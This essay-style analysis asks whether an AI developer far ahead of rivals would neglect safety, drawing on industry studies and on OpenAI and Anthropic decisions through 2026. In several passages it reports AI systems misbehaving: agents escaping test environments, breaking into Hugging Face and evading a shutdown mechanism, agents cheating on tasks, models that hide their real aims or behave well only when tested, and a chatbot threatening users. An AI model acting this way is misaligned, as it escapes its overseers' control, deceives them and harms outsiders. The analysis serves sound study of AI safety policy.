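Studies of other industries suggest that competition improves the kinds of quality that buyers can see and care about. The economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans treated for heart attacks under Medicare, the public insurance scheme. In 1991, patients in areas with the least competition between hospitals were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients in areas with the most, a difference of about 4%. Medicare fixed the prices, so hospitals had to attract these patients in other ways.

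Competition had the opposite effect in England in the 1990s, when hospitals also competed on price. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that competition raised death rates after heart attacks while shortening waiting times. The health authorities that paid for treatment could easily compare waiting times but had little information about death rates.

Competition can do more harm when customers benefit from lax standards. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Lenient testing gave drivers the certificates they wanted but made the air dirtier for everyone else. The evidence on industrial pollution is less consistent. Trout cites a study that found industries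 with fewer competitors spent more on pollution control, and later research that contradicts it.

An AI developer with no close rivals might therefore become careless about faults that annoy its customers. It would not necessarily take less care to protect outsiders, because competition may never have encouraged that care. But hospitals and testing stations are very different from AI companies, and none of these studies involved a risk of catastrophe.

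### The cost of waiting

Caution seems more expensive when there is more to gain. A leader whose new AI could earn $2 billion a month gives up that much for every month of further testing. If a larger lead let it earn ten times as much, each month of testing would cost $20 billion, and managers who would have accepted the delay at the lower cost might refuse it.

But a company with more to gain may also have more to lose. Suppose a leader's future profits are worth $1 trillion today. At an interest rate of 10% a year, each month's delay reduces that value by about 0.8%, or $8 billion. If a month of alignment work makes a disaster that would destroy the company one percentage point less likely, it saves $10 billion on average, so the delay is worthwhile. If the profits are worth $10 trillion, the delay costs $80 billion and saves $100 billion, so the delay is still worthwhile.

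The size of the prize matters more if the company would survive the disaster. If the prize is $10 trillion and the disaster would cost the company only $1 trillion, the month of alignment work still costs $80 billion but saves only $10 billion, so a leader that cared only about profit would skip it.

A leader may also hurry because it expects others to catch up. A month of waiting uses up about 4% of a 24-month monopoly but about 17% of a six-month one, so a longer lead usually gives it less reason to hurry. The exception is when the leader wants something that only a very large lead can win. Managers who were 25 months ahead and believed that a two-year lead would let them dominate their rivals permanently could wait only one month before losing the chance.

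Even without close rivals, a company that is short of money may neglect safety because it worries more about going bankrupt next year than about a rare accident. Nancy Rose's study of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly if they were small. A leader in AI would face this pressure if it were a start-up losing billions of dollars a year, but not if it had a monopolist's profits.

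### Fewer people checking

Outside researchers can test a model once a company sells access to it, but not while the company keeps it for internal use. A developer with close competitors has to release its best models fairly soon or lose customers. A developer with a large lead could keep its best model private for years, and outsiders could not find the faults its own staff had missed. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that the operators of AI systems may have too little incentive to look for the harm they cause, and that a lack of transparency makes harm easier to cover up.

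Fewer teams would also be working with the most advanced AI. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of discovering a certain flaw in a training method. If four teams work independently, the chance that at least one discovers it is 76%. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) cites a related result from 1785, Condorcet's jury theorem. If independent judges are each right more often than not, their majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But AI teams are not very independent. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and train their models in similar ways, so they may overlook the same flaws.

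Each additional team could also cause an accident. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which a group of well-meaning people becomes more likely to do something harmful as it grows, because only one of them has to misjudge the danger. If five developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them releases it. Having a single leader would reduce this risk, even though fewer people would be there to catch the leader's mistakes.

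The leader could restore some of the scrutiny by giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes. The leader would still control which evaluators got access and what they could publish, unless the law specified both.

### Obedience without wider safeguards

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on other people. It has social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is making politics more polarised, and changes nothing. The system has good direct alignment because it does what its developer wants, but poor social alignment because of its effect on politics.

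A leader needs direct alignment to profit from its AI and to stay in control of it, but Korinek and Balwit warn that social alignment may be "an afterthought". A leader might spend heavily on making its AI obey its managers and very little on preventing the AI from helping them deceive the public. That would leave the risk of misuse as high as before, or even raise it, although the leader would not be neglecting alignment in the usual sense.

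Close competitors would correct this only in part, because their customers also pay for AI that serves them, not for AI that protects strangers. A dominant company might have more reason than a smaller one to protect strangers. If its AI did damage that reduced everyone's income by the same percentage, a company that earned 1% of the world's income would bear 1% of the loss, while one that earned 30% would bear 30%. But this gives the dominant company no reason to prevent harms that don't affect its income, such as political repression.

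A leader might also put resources into wider safeguards because it cared about other people. But Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudged what society wanted would in effect become a dictator. They suggest starting with goals that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding human extinction.

### Overconfidence after success

A company gets far ahead by making decisions that turn out well, and its managers may conclude that their judgement about safety is just as good. A clean safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. If each new model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 36% chance that 20 in a row caused none. The next model will also be more capable than any in the record, and a leader that is first to reach a new level of capability can't learn from other companies' accidents at that level.

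A leader without close rivals might also neglect alignment because people often underestimate the risk of rare disasters. Trout cites findings that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, believe they are less at risk than average, and judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall an example. Older companies in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage such risks better. AI companies are young, and the AI industry has had no disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

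These biases affect followers as well as leaders, and close competition may make them more dangerous. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, if five developers disagree about whether a new kind of model is safe, the most optimistic one will probably release it first, and the others will feel pressure to follow. A leader without close rivals can take time to hear from its more cautious employees, though its managers may be less inclined to listen after a long run of success.

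### Is self-interest enough?

The main reply to all these arguments is that a leader would itself suffer from misaligned AI. Its customers want AI that works, its managers want AI that obeys them, and a disaster could ruin the company. How well this reply works depends on the kind of accident. Trout sorts accidents by how large they are and by whether the victims are customers:

| | Customers are harmed | Outsiders are harmed |
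|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | An AI model gives a customer bad advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work |
| **Large and rare** | An AI coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a client's systems | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

A developer's self-interest works best at preventing small, frequent harm to its customers. Developers have tried hard to stop their models from making things up, because banks and other cautious customers will not rely on a model that does. A leader without rivals would still want those customers, since it earns nothing from people who decide not to use AI.

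*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of everyday reliability. One AI provider sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give wrong advice about cancellations. The businesses pay for any accidents, so they will pay a higher fee for a safer model. But the provider has to bargain over the fee and gets only part of the gain, so it may invest too little in safety.

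The shortfall depends on the provider's bargaining power. If customers pay flat subscription fees and the provider's safety training carries over moderately well to their tasks, Tsoy's formulas imply that a provider that captures half of the gain does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the whole industry's profit. A provider that captures 90% does about 81%. These figures apply while customers also do some safety training themselves, which makes up for what the provider leaves out. A larger lead would presumably give the provider more bargaining power, so in this model the provider would invest more in safety. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks.

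An AI's everyday reliability is also weak evidence that it is aligned. An AI that concealed its real aims would have good reason to do its ordinary work well, so customers would have nothing to complain about. Commercial success could therefore make managers more confident in a system that was seriously misaligned.

A company has even less selfish reason to prevent harm to outsiders, who cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. The law can help by making companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that had to pay for all of it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented.

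A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. It saves society $5 billion on average, so it is worth taking. But it saves a company worth $200 billion only $1 billion, so that company has no financial reason to take it. A company worth $800 billion would have a reason, because it would save $4 billion. By making a company richer, a large lead could therefore make it more careful about catastrophes it could afford to pay for. The extra wealth would make no difference if a catastrophe were so large that no court was left to award damages. A leader would still want to survive, but its own survival is a small part of what everyone would lose.

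Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could encourage more care by inspecting developers and charging more for risky conduct. But the policies developers typically hold almost certainly exclude catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates that even if insurers covered such catastrophes, they could provide at most about $20 billion for one company. Insurance can also make people less careful. Arrow's example was fire insurance, which weakens the owner's motive to prevent fires. Insurers limit this problem by monitoring their customers and leaving them to pay part of any loss, but they would struggle to judge the risk of a model far more advanced than any they had seen.

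Even a company that could pay for a disaster might expect the government to rescue it. Banks took greater risks before the 2008 financial crisis partly because they thought governments could not let them fail. Trout thinks AI companies could come to rely on the same protection as they become more important to the economy and to national security. A company with a large lead would be most tempted to rely on it. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, several other companies had models good enough for the government's work. If none did, the government might have to keep the leader in business even after a serious accident, and the company's managers would know this when they decided how much to spend on preventing one.

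## What leading developers have done with their leads

Most race models predict that a developer takes more care the further ahead it is, but under Premise 4, a developer without close rivals takes less. AI companies' conduct since 2022 offers some evidence on this question, though no developer has yet led by years. OpenAI was about a year ahead with GPT-4 in 2023, and the leaders of 2026 were only months ahead. Companies might act differently if no rival were close enough to threaten them.

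A developer's slowdown supports the race models only if its lead made the slowdown possible. A company might also slow down because it has had an accident, is short of chips, fears losing staff or expects a new law.

### OpenAI's year ahead with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) says that OpenAI spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because it was concerned that the release would speed up a race in which developers lowered their safety standards. Competitors did not release comparable models until early 2024, so OpenAI's lead was about a year by release dates.

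OpenAI had also asked forecasters how it could avoid speeding up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI did not wait that long. In hindsight, it could probably have waited until September 2023 and still been first, but it had no way to know how far its competitors had got.

OpenAI seems to have underestimated its lead. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had rushed out ChatGPT the previous November, using an older model, partly because its executives feared that a competitor would release a chatbot first. Anthropic did have a chatbot, the first version of Claude, but Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held it back for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. Most race models predict the opposite, that the leader will wait while the follower hurries.

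The public also got access to GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI launched it, when Microsoft began offering a chatbot based on the model in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The chatbot sent threats and declarations of love to some early users.

In July 2023, while it was still well ahead, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. The promise was less generous than it sounds because it did not cover chips OpenAI bought later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the 2026 amount.

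Even so, OpenAI apparently did not keep the promise. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

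This is the best evidence for premise 4 from an AI company, since OpenAI neglected long-term alignment research when it had the resources to do more. But its lead was shrinking during those months, and hundreds of millions of people wanted to use ChatGPT, which needed the same chips as the research. The shortfall could therefore have come from competition, the attraction of a fast-growing business, or both. Only the attraction of the business would remain if OpenAI had no rivals.

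OpenAI, by contrast, tested its models for longest when it was furthest ahead, as the race models predict. By May 2024, when it released GPT-4o, Anthropic and Google had models about as good as GPT-4. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week, though the company denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who had once had months to examine a new model now had days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. However, GPT-4 was a much larger advance on earlier models than GPT-4o was, and OpenAI had automated more of its testing by 2025, so it would have needed less time anyway.

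### Anthropic's promise to pause if it is ahead

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead of it. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

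Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

The policy still provides for a pause, but under narrower conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Version 3.4* (2026), the latter in force since July, both include an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". A critical essay, *The pause Anthropic deleted*, describes the new rule as a pause that applies only if Anthropic's leaders decide both that the company is the front-runner and that the danger is "material".

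A rule like this follows the logic of the race models, in which only a leader can stop without falling behind. It also limits how long a pause can last. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and stops all its capability work. After three months a competitor catches up, and Anthropic can start again because it is no longer the front-runner. If the missing safeguards take a year to build, Anthropic would restart nine months before they were ready. With a two-year lead, it could finish them and still be a year ahead.

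The rule also leaves the decision to people who would lose money by pausing. They could avoid a pause by concluding that a competitor's unreleased model might be as good as their own, which outsiders could not easily disprove. An independent body with access to several companies' unreleased models could judge this more credibly.

Anthropic made its unconditional promise while it was behind other developers and withdrew it after reaching the front, which is the order to expect if premise 4 is true. But the promise was very easy to keep in 2023, because Anthropic's models were far from the levels that required difficult safeguards. It became much harder to keep as the models approached those levels, which could explain the timing whether or not Anthropic was ahead.

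An Anthropic employee who pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for making the promise seem firmer than it was. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. At the least, the episode shows that a leader's voluntary promise is weak evidence of what it will do once keeping the promise becomes a disadvantage.

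### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had equally good tools. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

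Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, its best AI, off the general market for about two months. By Anthropic's own scores, the model was three to six months ahead of those on sale at the time, so the company could wait with little risk of losing customers to a competitor. A lead is supposed to help by allowing this kind of delay. If a competitor had been about to release an equally capable model, holding Mythos back would have protected the public much less and cost Anthropic more.

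But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Mythos was much more expensive than its predecessor, so Anthropic might not have had enough chips to serve every customer who wanted it. Restricting access also made it harder for competitors to distill the model. Because safety and profit both favoured restricting access, the decision is weak evidence of which Anthropic values more. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues more generally that Anthropic feels justified in aggressively favouring its business because it believes in its own commitment to safety.

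The restriction was also a precaution against misuse by hackers, not against faults in the model's aims. Anthropic's staff continued to use Mythos, including for research. The two months gave other organisations time to repair their software, but did not slow development of the next model or give alignment researchers extra time before it arrived.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents and worrying test results. In July, its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had secured each kind of work separately.

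On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

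These measures took computing power as well as time. OpenAI began to monitor far more of its models' activity during research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored activity used. That is a substantial amount, but it does not make up for the computing power the Superalignment team did not get. Monitoring helps a company catch a misbehaving model, but it does not replace alignment research, which aims to build models that behave well in the first place. OpenAI treats the two as separate safeguards.

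The slowdown was short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company eventually concluded that Astra did have critical hacking ability but that its safeguards were now good enough. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

On 20 September another OpenAI research model found a gap in its network traffic filter and escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The mechanism meant to shut it down failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and has since cut off frontier training from the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

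During that pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On the same day OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before they continue its reinforcement learning. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

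The race models would not have predicted these decisions, because OpenAI had no clear lead and its closest competitor was not stopping. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its August pause, Anthropic argued in a report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down because its safeguards had visibly failed or seemed likely to fail. A developer can evidently become more careful without being far ahead, at least for a few weeks after a frightening accident.

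OpenAI may also have paused to keep its researchers. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, competition for staff helped make OpenAI careful, and a company two years ahead would face less of that pressure.

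A shortage of chips may have made the later pause less costly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power by 11 September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that are not training a new model can sometimes serve customers instead. But the shortage would not explain why OpenAI shelved a finished model, since it could have sold that model rather than waste what it had spent on training.

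### Anthropic's delay in November

In the autumn, Anthropic took its most direct steps to slow its own progress. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', whether or not other companies did the same. In November, he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

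As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that it plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team.

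The transfer of engineers may turn out to be the most important of these measures for premise 4. Time helps alignment only if people spend it on alignment work, and a company that moves engineers off capability work is making a choice that, according to premise 4, a leader will avoid. But some of those engineers may work on security or on filters against misuse, which would not count as investment in alignment.

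Lifland published a table of the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much the delays would achieve. It also includes the longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. Each figure is the median of a wide range of possible results.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
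| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every developer | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

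The pretraining delay does so little in this model because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can improve their methods in December and use them when training begins in January. The AI Futures Project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect several times as large would set progress back by only a couple of weeks. The waiting period is more effective because it slows the feedback from one generation of AI to the next, but the estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is generous. It assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

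Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But if Anthropic's research hardly slows down, its competitors will gain much less than six weeks on it, and the delay will do little to postpone danger.

The six weeks could still be useful. Anthropic will have better defences before it has new weights that someone could steal, whether or not dangerous capabilities are postponed. Alignment researchers will also have more time to improve the training process before the next model goes through it.

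Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay changes Anthropic's normal schedule. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, the LessWrong user Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use its computing power for their later training anyway. Another user replied that an employee would probably expose such a serious deception. The evaluators working inside Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the company's earlier plans with how it used its chips during the six weeks, provided Anthropic let them publish the answer.

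RogerDearnaley, another commenter, estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, by about the same amount that autumn. Deutscher reports that a few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. If both companies slow down by six weeks, neither falls behind the other. So Anthropic's delay may be less an example of a leader using up its lead than of two close competitors slowing down at about the same time.

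Political and internal pressure could also have contributed. Amodei's November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut and about a month before a new Congress, as calls for restrictions on AI grew. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

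Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but adds that at other times the company has not done the right thing, and that sometimes it had little choice.

### Why not slow down by more?

RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally with a rough calculation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that advanced AI turns out well if Anthropic develops it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good result is 70%. A long pause that cut its chance of being first to 10% would lower that to 62%.

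The same reasoning can support a shorter delay. Suppose a few months of extra alignment work would raise Anthropic's own chance of success from 80% to 85% but lower its chance of being first from 50% to 45%. The overall chance of a good result would then rise slightly, to about 71%. If Anthropic's lead were so large that the delay did not affect who was first, the overall chance would rise to 72.5%. A developer that reasons this way should spend more time on safety as its lead grows, until further work no longer makes its AI safer.

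The weakness of this argument is that every developer can supply its own numbers. If OpenAI's managers believe that the 80% figure applies to them and the 60% figure to Anthropic, they too will conclude that they must not fall behind. Each company will then slow down only as much as it can without losing its place.

### Asking governments to slow everyone down

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies tried to avoid this problem by asking for a slowdown that would apply to all the companies. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept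 any single company from slowing down alone. Amodei signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

The signatories' explanation supports the view that close competition makes developers less careful. The signatories know their companies well, and some were criticising their own employers. But blaming competition also suits a company that does not want to slow down, because it shifts responsibility to the government.

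The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main accusations against the statement: that the companies want regulation they can use to their advantage, are advertising their virtue, are naive about China, and are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. It finds some merit in all of them.

The accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, is most plausible for rules that slow every developer equally. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and a new law halves every developer's speed. The follower now needs six months to reach the leader's current position, so the law has doubled the lead. A rule that stops only developers above a certain level of capability would shrink the lead, because followers could catch up while the leader waited. The statement did not commit its signatories to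 either kind of rule, and some signatories worked for followers, so it is weak evidence of a plan to protect the leaders.

Companies' responses to specific legislative proposals are more informative. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of calling for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. An audit would not stop OpenAI's research or help its competitors overtake it, especially if the same law applied to them. Competitive pressure is therefore a weaker explanation for opposing audits than for refusing to pause unilaterally.

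The American government gave the companies little encouragement to slow down. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China would not pause either. If China pulled ahead in AI, he said, "then nothing else matters". Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors that month, but Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

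### Are leaders more careful than followers?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asks independent experts to grade developers' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received a D or a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. These grades predate the pauses and delays of 2026.

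The security company Gray Swan measured how models behave instead of what companies promise. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) recorded how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. The table gives both sets of results for the companies that appear in each.

| Developer | *AI Safety Index* grade, December 2025 | Cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
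| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) and 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The developers of the most capable models did better on both measures, which is the opposite of what one might expect if premise 4 held for companies with leads of a few months. But this pattern does not show that being ahead made these companies careful.

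Another possible explanation is that careful companies tend to get ahead. Customers prefer agents that do the work properly to agents that fake the result, and many researchers prefer to work for a company with a good reputation for safety. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before the company had any product, so its lead cannot have been the original cause of its caution. Wealth could also explain the pattern, because a rich company can afford better models and a larger safety team whether or not its competitors are close.

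Cheating rates may reflect the model more than the company. Google's two results differ by almost 55 percentage points, far more than Google's best result differs from OpenAI's. Google faced the same competitors with both models, so its position in the race cannot explain the difference. A more capable model may cheat less because it can complete more of the tasks honestly. It may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it.

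The index can also reward policies and publications that a large company has more staff to produce. A company's actions can differ greatly from its promises, as the history of the Superalignment team shows.

Comparing a company with itself at different times would remove some of these difficulties, since its founders and culture change more slowly than its position in the race. OpenAI, for example, shortened its testing periods after competitors caught up with GPT-4, although its models and methods also changed. A better test would compare the size of a company's lead with its spending on alignment over several years, but Anthropic's 6% estimate for safety work covers only one week.

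## One leading project or several competing ones

If close races make developers careless and large leads let a few people gain power, a policy that reduces one danger may increase the other. A government that merged competing projects would reduce the pressure to race but concentrate power. If it instead helped trailing projects catch up, it would spread power but leave the leader less time for alignment.

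Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines an extreme merger, in which Western countries combine all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one project. This rough research note, with tentative conclusions, compares one project with several on race pressure, concentration of power and information security (protecting model weights and research secrets from theft).

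### What a merger would do to the race

A single project would have no Western competitor pushing it to move faster, but Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and a government could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. A merger would also end any race to the top, in which companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

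Merging the American projects could either increase or reduce their lead over China. If American companies pooled their chips, they might build a larger lead and could then pause for longer once AI became dangerous. For example, if pooling brought human-level AI forward by six months, a seven-month lead would grow to 13 months. But if China responded by merging its own projects and gained eight months, the lead would shrink to five months. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also slow the merged American project, and China might try to hold it back, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

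A longer lead might not produce a longer pause, because a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China could find it politically hard to stop just when a pause would be most useful.

### Power and security in a single project

A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also have less commercial reason to sell its best AI widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI than if several companies were competing for customers. Forethought adds that the project would probably work more closely with the government, because a president has time to deal closely with one project but not with many.

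A charter could limit the power of a single leading project, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models and by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But these limits would depend on the people in charge continuing to respect them, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, whatever its managers would prefer.

A single project would probably have better information security at first, since it would have fewer systems to defend and the government would help protect them. However, it would be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. The government could also protect several competing companies, or require them to meet high security standards themselves.

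Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It thinks that having a good version of either arrangement rather than a bad one matters more than whether there is one project or several.

### The reply from supporters of a single project

Forethought lists several ways its best guess could be wrong, and these make a good case for a single project. The most important is that misaligned AI may be much more dangerous than a seizure of power. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and acknowledges that many other people's estimates are higher.

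The table uses invented figures to show why this matters. In both cases, a single project cuts the risk from misaligned AI by a third and raises the risk of a seizure of power from 5% to 12%. For simplicity, the example assumes that the two disasters are equally bad and never happen together.

| | Misaligned AI | Seizure of power | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High alignment risk, several projects** | 30% | 5% | 35% |
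| **High alignment risk, one project** | 20% | 12% | 32% |
| **Low alignment risk, several projects** | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| **Low alignment risk, one project** | 6% | 12% | 18% |

So people can reasonably disagree about a merger just because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Forethought would also dispute the assumption that a single project reduces alignment risk by a third, because it expects a merger to make China race harder and thinks governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies.

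Supporters of a merger can answer that such regulation has been slow to arrive. In September 2026, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives.

They also have a strong argument about theft, because a lead does little for safety if a rival can steal the leader's weights. RAND defines five levels of security for AI developers. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states. No company met it as of 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Forethought sees no reason in principle why the American government couldn't secure several companies, but admits that its writers are not experts on this.

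A weaker argument is that rising costs will force a merger anyway. Forethought replies that two companies can both survive if AI earns more than twice what it costs one company to develop. If each company spends $20 billion on development and they split a $50 billion market equally, each makes a profit of $5 billion. Rising costs may therefore reduce the number of projects but still leave more than one.

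### Spreading capability more widely

A government that feared concentrated power could try to keep competitors close behind the leader. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues that a few private companies are deciding who can work on the most advanced AI. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed it was entitled to make the decision.

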